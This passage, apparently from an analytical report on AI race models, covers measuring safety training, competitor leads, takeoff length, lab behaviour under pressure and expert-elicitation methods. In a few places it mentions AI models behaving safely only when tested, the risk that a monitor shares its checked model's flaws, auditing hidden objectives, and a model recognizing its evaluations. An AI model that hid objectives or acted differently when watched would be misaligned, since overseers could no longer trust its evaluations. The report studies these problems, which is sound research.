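Multiplying the probabilities for each step is valid only if the steps fail independently. If two generators each fail to start 2 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 2,500 attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both, such as contaminated fuel, they will fail together about once in 430 attempts. Shared causes could matter much more for AI, because the monitor is often a copy of the model it checks or closely related to it. An AI model might also behave safely only when it is being tested, which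 is not a concern with generators.

### Experiments that would measure the safety function

Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers can copy the system they want to study, so they can test the effect of safety training experimentally. They could take one model before its safety training, make twelve copies, and randomly give each copy zero, one, four or sixteen units of safety compute. A separate team would then measure how often each copy misbehaves, without knowing how much safety compute it received. Since the copies start out identical, differences between the groups that are too large to be chance would be due to the safety training.

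Several levels of effort are worth testing because the results show the shape of the curve. If the four groups misbehaved in 8, 4, 3.2 and 3 percent of tests, more safety training of the same kind would evidently not get the rate much below 3 percent. Comparing only the first two groups would have suggested that each further unit of effort might halve the rate.

Such tests need large samples. An 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 2 to 1 percent requires about 2,300 independent trials per group. If the starting rate is one in 47,000, the rate at which Anthropic's monitors blocked decisions, detecting a halving requires about 2.2 million trials per group. Samples of that size are feasible because Anthropic's agents make more than a billion decisions a month. The number of separately trained copies of a model is a tighter constraint. Training runs differ by chance, so thousands of trials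 on one copy would not show whether another copy trained in the same way would behave the same.

The tests also have to find flaws that a model hides. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. Four teams are too few to show how the chance of catching a hidden objective grows with effort. Repeating the exercise with many models, and randomly varying the auditors' hours and access, would show this.

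Varying safety training measures what existing methods achieve, whereas the safety yield measures how quickly research improves them. A developer could estimate the yield by applying the best safety methods of 2025 and of 2026 to copies of the same model, with the same compute for each. If the older methods left a misbehavior rate of 6 percent and the newer ones 3 percent, a year of research would have halved the rate. Provided the misbehavior rate in tests is proportional to the hazard, that corresponds to a yield of 0.058 a month, compared with the 0.086 that Gan fitted.

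The developer could then apply the 2025 methods to a model from 2026. If the methods reduced misbehavior 20-fold in the older model but only fivefold in the newer one, they would have lost much of their protective effect within a year. This comparison would replace another of Gan's assumptions with a measurement. Outsiders can't run these comparisons alone, because the tests require copies of unreleased models at several stages of training. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organizations and give them the same access as its internal risk assessors. These evaluators would be well placed to assign the copies at random and withhold the results from the teams whose methods they were testing.

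## Measuring the race and how competitors behave in it

Race models also need numbers about the competitors, such as how far ahead the leader is, what winning is worth and how much each side minds losing. Outsiders can estimate some of these from released AI systems, company accounts and share prices, but for others the best available figure is one person's guess.

### How far ahead the leader is

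According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei estimated in an essay of November 30, 2026 that only a few months usually separate the leading American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Amodei runs one of those labs, so his estimates are informed, but they are not measurements. He gave them while arguing that a six-week delay by his own company was substantial, and a delay looks larger when leads are short.

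Analysts usually measure the gap between a leader and its rival by comparing benchmark scores. The gap is the time since the leader first reached the rival's current score. This measure can be wrong because outsiders can test only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. If a leader keeps each model to itself for four months while its rival releases everything immediately, the gap measured from released models is four months too short.

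Even a perfect benchmark gap measures the lead in months of progress at the leader's pace, so it can differ from the time a follower would need to catch up at its own pace if the leader stopped. METR has estimated that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025. Suppose a leader moving at that pace is eight months ahead and then halts. A follower still moving at the old pace would need 15 months to catch up, while one that had sped up as much as the leader would need eight. For Amodei's range of six to 12 months, catching up would take between six months and almost two years. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up after an American halt falls inside that range. It is consistent with a 12-month gap if both countries move equally fast, or a six-month gap if China moves at half the American pace.

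Copying makes the conversion harder. Harvard economist Jason Furman argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* that it is almost impossible to stop knowledge in this field from spilling over. A follower that learns from the leader's work quickly reproduces existing advances, but it has less to copy as it gets closer and nothing once it catches up. China's record of keeping up with American labs as they advance is therefore a poor guide to how fast it would overtake them if they stopped.

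Compute data give another estimate of the leader's lead. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, models a race won by the first country to accumulate enough compute for artificial general intelligence. The follower pays 1.6 times as much for each unit of compute, a ratio based on America's compute advantage over China. Currie set the task's difficulty so that a country spending 2 percent of its GDP on AI succeeds in about seven years, and one spending 4 percent in about five. With these numbers, a follower that spends the same share of GDP as the leader arrives 15 or 16 months later. This is longer than Amodei's range, perhaps because the model leaves out everything that China could copy.

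The next table converts leads into chances of winning, using Gan's contest formula with two competitors.

| Lead | Half of Gan's κ (0.0375 a month) | Gan's κ (0.075) | Double Gan's κ (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 53% | 56% | 61% |
| 6 months | 56% | 61% | 71% |
| 12 months | 61% | 71% | 86% |

The odds here depend only on the lead multiplied by κ, so doubling either has the same effect. Amodei's figures for China leave the lead uncertain by a factor of two, but nobody has measured κ. Any real evidence about the contest would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the odds more than better benchmark comparisons would.

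### How long the takeoff lasts

The AI Futures Project forecasts that Gan cites have medians of 9 to 18 months for the length of the takeoff period. In November 2026 the group's forecasters moved their expected dates for its milestones much earlier. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, they all expect a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, to arrive in 2027. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, roughly the end of takeoff, will arrive before 2028. If the researcher has to come first, each forecaster must think it at least that likely that the two will arrive within about a year of each other. The whole takeoff would last longer, because it starts when AI automates software engineering.

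These forecasts are unstable. Before the update, forecaster Eli Lifland's median for the arrival of the superhuman researcher was about 2030. Mowshowitz also thinks it could arrive in 2027, but puts the chance below 50 percent.

The largest reason for the change was a METR report on the pace of research at Anthropic, published on November 5. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. They used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with research and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause it.

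METR gave little weight to a more dramatic figure from informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. The staff put little effort into their answers, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

METR also warns that its figure may be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. If the earlier pace was 20 percent below normal, for example, a speedup of 1.9 would be only about 1.5 relative to the normal pace. But automating more research tasks could increase the speedup.

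Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

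Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Of the redacted material, this analysis would help most in estimating takeoff length, because a bottleneck in data or algorithms could stop the pace from rising. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but has little confidence in that conclusion.

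Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, in a study with richer public data than METR's, used a similar measure and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, based on internal OpenAI data about the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. Between June and October, that length grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

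To convert a speedup into a takeoff length, an analyst also needs to know how much progress the takeoff period covers. If it covers as much as labs would have made in 24 months at the old pace, takeoff would last about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, 13 months at 1.9 times and eight months at three times. Twice as much progress would double all three figures. The speedup would also change during takeoff. In Gan's model, the pace of research with a given amount of compute rises tenfold during takeoff, whereas METR measured a period before takeoff had begun.

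A range from under nine months to 36 months is therefore still reasonable for the length of takeoff. In Gan's model, this length changes racing risk only modestly when κ stays fixed. It matters more to a government that needs time to pass a law or negotiate an agreement before takeoff ends.

### What winning is worth

Furman thinks AI companies' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect if the winner were going to take most of the market. Google and Meta did dominate their markets, but they had strong network effects. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it. A person can use Claude while everyone else uses ChatGPT, and switching between them is fairly easy, so Furman doubts that an AI company will dominate in the same way.

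He also expects fewer and fewer customers to need the best model. He compares AI to cars, where a top speed of 500 miles an hour would matter to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. The exceptions are cybersecurity, military and intelligence work, where the second-best system may be useless against an opponent who has the best.

In Gan's terms, the prize share π would be low for most of the market and high for security. As an invented example, if a quarter of the market had a prize share of 1 and the rest had 0.2, the overall share would be 0.4. This illustrates why a model of a race between governments may need a higher prize share than a model of a race between companies.

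The high valuations contradict Furman less than they seem to. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock-market listing in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). This shows that investors expect AI companies to be worth a great deal, but not how they expect that value to be divided among the companies. In Gan's example, three evenly matched labs end up with payoffs of 4, 1 and 1, so each is worth 2 to an investor beforehand. Each would also be worth 2 if the winner took all 6, or if all three were certain to get the same amount. Heavy spending is ambiguous in the same way, since a company might build data centers to win a prize or to serve a huge market that it expects to share.

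Changes in a lab's share price when its lead changes could help show how much investors value that lead. At Gan's starting values, a lab that is level with its rivals loses about 4 percent of its expected payoff if it arrives six weeks later. When Anthropic's six-week training delay made headlines, its shares rose by about 7 percent that morning, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company. The rise is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it. Anthropic had also already disclosed in October that it was delaying the training run by more than a month.

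Even a clean test of this kind would measure only the product κπ, which determines the cost of a short delay. Analysts could estimate the prize share separately if one lab pulled decisively ahead. Once investors were sure that lab would win, its value would double from 2 to 4 if the prize share were 0.5, and triple to 6 if it were 1.

Furman's claim that the race has no finish line is a deeper challenge to Gan's contest, which has a single winner whose advantage lasts. Suppose instead that the leading lab earns 2 each month, the others earn 1, and the lead can change hands at any time. A lab that falls behind for six weeks misses out on about 1.4 in earnings and can then regain first place, so it would have much less reason to cut safety than a lab that might lose its position forever.

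The disagreement depends on what would happen during takeoff, but Furman's evidence comes from products that people use today. If AI systems start to design their successors without human help, a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up, and the race would have a finish line after all. The race might still have no finish line if rivals could copy each advance within weeks. Current evidence can't settle this, so a modeler should try values of π across most of the range from 0 to 1.

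### How much competitors mind losing

Enmity, η, is an attitude, so prices and benchmarks don't measure it. Currie uses history to get a rough value. By 1980, 35 years after its defeat in the Second World War, Japan's GDP per person was about 77 percent of America's. Currie infers from this that winners may treat losers fairly well, and assumes that the loser of an AI race would give up 20 to 30 percent of its consumption.

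That scale differs from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which measures a rival's success against a disaster, but Currie's other assumptions allow a conversion between the two. In the thesis, utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption at today's American level. Life at that level therefore has a value of 6, and death has a value of 0. Losing 30 percent of consumption subtracts 0.36, or 6 percent of the total, so η is only 0.06. Even a 90 percent loss would make η just 0.38.

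These values are far below the 0.75 or 1 that other modelers have assumed. But postwar Japan is a single case, and income leaves out things that countries care about, such as independence and security. Enmity in a race model also depends on what each side fears beforehand, and Japan's government in 1945 might have expected something much worse than what happened.

A survey could measure those fears by asking respondents the highest chance of disaster they would accept to make sure that their side wins instead of its rival. Winning with a probability p of disaster is worth 1 − p, and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η. The two are equal when p = η, so the highest risk a respondent would accept is the estimate of their enmity. Someone with an η of 0.06 would accept up to a 6 percent chance of disaster, and someone with an η of 0.75 would accept up to 75 percent.

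Questions about AI in general don't measure how much people would mind losing the race. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they could still dread a Chinese victory. Furman found sincere concern about AI safety when he visited China in May. This is evidence that people there take catastrophe seriously, but not that they would be content to lose.

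In Currie's thesis, the estimated chance of human survival can depend heavily on a guess about enmity. In the simpler model, each unit of AI use raises consumption by about 10 percent and the risk of extinction by about 1 percent. If the leader's advantage is 1.8 units and the loser gives up 30 percent of its consumption, humanity has a 25 percent chance of surviving, compared with 67 percent under the best possible policy. (The draft prints these as 0.25% and 0.67%, but its formula gives 25% and 67%.) If the loser gives up only 20 percent, which is also within Currie's range, the chance of survival is 52 percent.

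Those probabilities can't be used as forecasts. The thesis is a draft with unfinished passages, and the race in the 25 percent case continues until consumption has grown a millionfold. Currie also varies the leader's advantage in this model, because that advantage has no clear real-world meaning. The version with compute data has a measurable gap, but it still relies on guesses about enmity and safety, including that AI has a 90 percent chance of ending in catastrophe without safety spending and that such spending could remove nine tenths of that risk.

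### An experiment with a simulated race

Knowing the payoffs would not be enough to predict a race if competitors don't respond to them as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when unsafe development is faster. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Of these participants, 44 percent were from South Africa, and the average age was 28.

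Each participant played one of two companies in a race. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it took nine rounds on average. In each round, each player earned 1 unit if both chose safe and 2 if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

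The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied received 50 each. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of a setback.

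The table gives each player's expected payoff over nine rounds if both always made the same choice. It also compares observed behavior from the second round onward with the equilibrium that Fernández Domingos and Han calculated for players who can choose among four simple strategies.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Payoff if both always play safe | Payoff if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices in equilibrium | Unsafe choices observed |
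|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 100% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 0% | 56% |

With a 60 percent maximum, both players would do much better if both played safe, but one who plays safe against an unsafe rival loses the race and earns about 5. With a 90 percent maximum, the danger is high enough to make safe play an equilibrium, but participants chose unsafe development about as often as at 60 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned this comparison before collecting data, and found a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. They added the 10 percent group later. It played unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was barely significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

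Participants therefore reacted far less to the danger than the equilibrium predicts. This is a reason for caution about models like Gan's, in which labs slow down sharply when the danger at full speed rises to 90 percent. Each participant's willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict unsafe play.

The rival's previous move was a better predictor. Suppose a participant had a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe after a round in which both players chose safe. If the rival had instead chosen unsafe, that chance would rise to about 65 percent in the full statistical model. But this model doesn't account for some pairs being generally more aggressive than others. In a version that does, which the researchers had planned in advance, the chance rises only from 50 to 57 percent, and the effect just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

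The effect in the paper's title has weaker support. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step further behind raised a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to 57 percent. This result is significant in the full model, which accounts for each player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not in the model without it (p = 0.11). For participants who had just played unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with more unsafe play when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han present these analyses as exploratory and warn that they don't isolate cause and effect.

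They also mention earlier contest experiments in which people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got a larger share of the prize. Their own experiment can't show how much competition adds to risk-taking, because every participant had a rival and the size of the prize never changed. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

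Online recruits, like the students in many economics experiments, are a weak guide to the leaders of AI laboratories for other reasons too. The recruits played an anonymous stranger for a few pounds and had no board, investors or staff who might resign. Average behaviour across hundreds of people is also a poor guide to a race between a few companies, where one reckless leader can matter more than several careful ones. If each of five leaders had an independent 20 percent chance of abandoning safety under pressure, the chance of at least one doing so would be 67 percent.

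Strategy games can use participants who know more about AI. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), which Fernández Domingos and Han cite, analyzes such games. The games can reveal moves that a modeler has overlooked, such as a secret project or a broken agreement. Parameter values are harder to get from them. If the designers decide how dangerous a game's AI is, the number of simulated disasters reflects that decision. Role players also know that nobody will be hurt.

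### What laboratories have done under pressure

Real companies give something up when they make decisions, though outsiders often can't tell how much. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks would improve security and alignment, and that no incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers who had worked on capabilities moved to safety and security teams, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

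The six-week delay may be weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that a lab with close rivals can't risk slowing down. It is the delay to one training run, and a race model needs the delay to dangerous capabilities. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled this second delay in December 2026 and got a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of six weeks. Such a large difference is plausible because research continued at Anthropic and its rivals did not stop.

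In Gan's model, the estimated reduction in risk depends heavily on the length of delay a modeler assumes. If all labs reached dangerous capabilities six weeks later, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent. A delay of two or three days would lower it by only about 0.2 percentage points. Neither calculation includes any further benefit from moving engineers to safety work.

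Anthropic's loss changes in the same proportion, from about 4 percent of its expected payoff if it really lost six weeks to about 0.2 percent if it lost two or three days. Accepting the larger loss would be evidence that a lab cares a lot about safety or thinks the contest is not very sensitive to timing. Many labs might accept the smaller loss, so the decision does little to narrow the range of κ.

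Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. It accepts that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in the company's listing documents would carry legal risk. But Anthropic released new models in September and on November 9, so the delay did not hold back the products it was selling at the time. Anthropic may have given up more earlier in the year, when it kept Claude Mythos from general release between February and June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months.

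OpenAI's record is mixed as well. Rodriguez reports that the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognized about half of the tests, and OpenAI released it anyway. A modeler would estimate OpenAI to be much more cautious from the pause alone than from the release alone.

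OpenAI has also put a conditional strategy in writing. Since 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This resembles the behavior of the participants who played unsafe after their rivals had done so. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first offer to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. The training delay had no such condition. A race model that gives each lab one fixed level of caution can't represent OpenAI's clause or the change in Anthropic's terms.

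Competition can sometimes favor safety. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them. He says other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects some candidates praise these practices to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how important the practices are. If the effect is real, though, some safety measures help a company hire, and their safety tax could be zero or negative.

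Public statements are the weakest evidence about how leaders will behave. Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18. These actions may be consistent, since a company can favor a common rule and still race without one, as the labs in Gan's model do. So we can't tell from a leader's support for a slowdown what the company will do alone. Leaders also speak to investors, regulators and possible recruits. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public August risk report understated how much its research was speeding up.

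Analysts could get better data without having to trust these statements. A lab could tell an independent evaluator when it plans to start each large training run, release each model and complete each safety test. The evaluator could then record every delay, the lab's stated reason and what rivals were doing at the time. After a few dozen such decisions, analysts could start to estimate how much labs cut back on safety when they fall behind.

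## Asking experts for the numbers

Even a complete record of delays and safety tests would not show how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is, because nobody has been through one. Modelers have to rely on judgment for that and for much of the safety function. Gan's safety yield already depends on judgment. Expert elicitation is a more careful way to get such numbers. Experts give probability distributions instead of single guesses, explain their reasons to one another, and revise their answers before an analyst combines them.

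### From a definition to a distribution

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that two experts with the same beliefs would give the same answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years was only 5 percent, even if AI progresses rapidly. An expert asked only about an "AI disaster" could reasonably give either number.

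The choice of experts can decide the result. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. One commenter objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared certain views. The commenter also objected that, before the poll, the organizers had given attendees memos that treated the danger of people using AI to seize power as a priority. Surveying more people from the same circle would not solve these problems. A panel on the safety function should also include engineers who run large training runs, security specialists and people who have studied accidents in other industries.

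The facilitator then trains the experts with practice questions whose answers are known. Most people give ranges that are too narrow, and seeing their own misses helps them widen the next ones.

For the real questions, experts state quantiles, the values below which they think the truth has a given chance of falling. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, asked for a median, a 50 percent range and a 90 percent range. An AI expert's median estimate might be that a year of safety research would remove 30 percent of later hazard, with a 50 percent range of 15 to 45 and a 90 percent range of 2 to 75. The median doesn't have to be in the middle of a range, as the facilitator explained to experts in *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), who gave confidential estimates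 of price changes under fixed scenarios.

Experts next see each other's answers and reasons, preferably without names so that junior people don't defer to senior ones. They then revise their answers, and the analyst combines them. Three widely used protocols differ in these last steps.

### SHELF and IDEA

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, which collects experts' judgments in a workshop. Experts receive a dossier of evidence, and each privately sets the lowest and highest plausible values, then the median, then the quartiles. To find the lower quartile, an expert picks the value that splits the range below the median into two equally likely parts. The facilitator fits a smooth curve to each expert's answers and displays the curves together.

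After discussing why their estimates differ, the experts agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so they don't have to agree on what they personally believe. If one expert thinks a year of research removes 10 percent of the hazard and another thinks 60 percent, and both have decent arguments, that observer should be very unsure. The distribution should therefore be wide, because a narrow one around 35 percent would represent neither expert's view.

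The fistula study criticizes committees and the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, for forcing agreement and hiding uncertainty. SHELF partly avoids these problems because a group can agree on a wide distribution. But a persuasive participant can still sway the whole group, so the analyst should publish each expert's distribution alongside the group's.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") does not require experts to agree. Experts answer alone, discuss everyone's anonymous answers, and answer again in private. The analyst then averages the second answers, usually with equal weights. For each question, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

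Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one. Suppose an expert's best guess is that a year of research removes 30 percent of the hazard, with a range of 10 to 60 percent and 60 percent confidence. To get a 90 percent range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end moves from 20 points below the best guess to 30 below, and the upper end from 30 above to 45 above, so the new range is 0 to 75 percent. This is a rule of thumb and can produce impossible values. If the expert had put the lower end at 5 percent, it would have moved to −7.5. Many analysts would replace that with zero, although a negative number could be right in this case, because safety research that also speeds up capability might increase the hazard.

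### Scores and weights in Cooke's model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, called seed questions, which the analyst mixes with the real ones. Seed questions cover closely related subjects, and the experts don't know the answers. According to *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*, the study team may know the answers at the time of the interview or learn them later in the study.

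Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5 percent of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45 percent in each of the middle two and 5 percent in the highest. With 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. To measure how far the actual counts are from this, the analyst calculates

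D = 2N·Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i, and pᵢ is the expected share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads it from a standard statistical table, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could do well on this score with very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow:

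I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ).

Here rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that interval i covers. The analyst averages I over the questions and multiplies that average by the calibration score to get the expert's weight before scaling. In this invented example, the quantiles shown are typical of each expert's answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each of the four intervals | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
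| D | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 10, 40, 80 | 35, 40, 50 |
| Information score | 0.13 | 1.45 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Share of the weight | 90% | 10% |

Expert B is 11 times as informative as A but gets a tenth of the weight, because eight of the 20 true answers fell outside B's 90 percent ranges. The method is designed so that calibration affects the weights more than information does. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a study of a World Health Organization project on foodborne disease, describes a factor of two in information as a very noticeable difference, while calibration scores can easily differ by a factor of 100. Many analysts also exclude experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff. A cutoff of 0.05 would exclude B and give A all the weight.

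For each question of interest, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. If A has a weight of 0.9 and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a year of research would halve the hazard, and B has a weight of 0.1 and thinks there is an 80 percent chance, the combined answer is 44 percent. Equal weights would give 60 percent.

### Whether the weights are worth having

Cooke's method has an impressive record against equal weights, but the best-known figures come from a test that favored it. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reviews a comparison by Cooke and Goossens across 45 studies. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of them, and higher than both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. Cooke and Goossens scored all three approaches with the measure that sets Cooke's weights, the product of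 calibration and information, and on the same seed questions. This favored Cooke's method, which gives more weight to the experts who did best on those questions.

Eggstaff and colleagues ran a fairer test on 62 studies. They split each study's seed questions in every possible way, each time using one part to set the weights and the other to measure performance. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”* presents these results as support for Cooke's weights, though its authors had used the method in their own work on sea-level rise.

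The World Health Organization's foodborne disease project, which combined experts in 112 panels, gives a more mixed result. In *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, equal weights tended to be better calibrated, while performance weights were much more informative. The researchers say this pattern is common because the least accurate experts often give the narrowest ranges. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, performance weights had the better combined score in 62 percent of cases. That is a modest advantage over the 50 percent expected by chance, and the cases are not independent because many of the panels shared experts.

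Performance weights can also give a few experts most of the influence over a panel's estimates. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions, and two surgical residents received 93 percent of the weight. The performance-weighted estimates of 30-day mortality ranged from 12 to 51 percent across the patients described, compared with 21 to 63 percent under equal weights. The residents may well have been the best judges, but 14 questions are not many to establish that.

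Bolger and Rowe, cited in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), argue that ten seed questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated. They calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. For example, a perfectly calibrated expert who gives 90 percent ranges for ten questions has a 7 percent chance of missing three or more. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain the truth only 70 percent of the time has a 15 percent chance of missing at most one. Related questions make calibration even harder to judge, because if five seed questions concern the same AI model, one mistake about that model may cause an expert to miss all five. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

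Race modelers have a harder time finding seed questions that test the right skill. They could ask experts to predict unpublished results, such as how much a new training method reduced deception in a set of tests. Someone who predicts these results well knows how safety techniques perform on today's models, but may not know how much the same techniques would lower the chance of losing control of a much stronger one. Until better evidence exists, equal weights are the safer default for the safety function, with Cooke's weights reported alongside. If the two answers differ a lot, readers should be able to see which experts account for the difference and what reasons they gave.

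### Questions that isolate the effect of safety work

Experts' answers about risk usually mix the effect of safety work with the effects of everything else that changes. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median expert gave 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. But AI in the slow scenario is only a capable assistant, while AI in the rapid one can match or surpass the best humans. The fivefold increase reflects both less time to prepare and much more powerful systems, so a question about the safety function has to hold capability constant.

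Experts would probably still disagree about the risk of catastrophe if they all assumed the same path for AI capability. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about when it would arrive. If the same is true of catastrophe, most of the disagreement would remain, and the analyst could then investigate it directly.

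The question also needs to specify how rivals behave. If an expert imagines one company pausing while the others race, their estimate will include the danger from the others.

The question must also be about intervening and not observing. Developers may spend more on safety where they see more danger, just as organizations that expect more attacks spend more on computer security. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, with these probabilities of catastrophe:

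| | Low safety effort | High safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment is hard | 80% | 60% |

High effort lowers the risk in both rows. Imposing it everywhere would lower the average risk from 50 to 35 percent. Now suppose developers can partly tell which case they are in, and make a high effort 80 percent of the time when alignment is hard but only 20 percent of the time when it is easy. High-effort developers then mostly face the hard problem, so their average risk is 50 percent, compared with 32 percent for low-effort developers. An expert's correct answer to "How risky is it when developers make a high effort?" would therefore make safety work look harmful.

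The bias can run the other way as well. On hearing that a company spends a quarter of its compute on safety, an expert may infer that it is also careful about security and hires cautious people. A question can block both inferences by assigning the effort at random:

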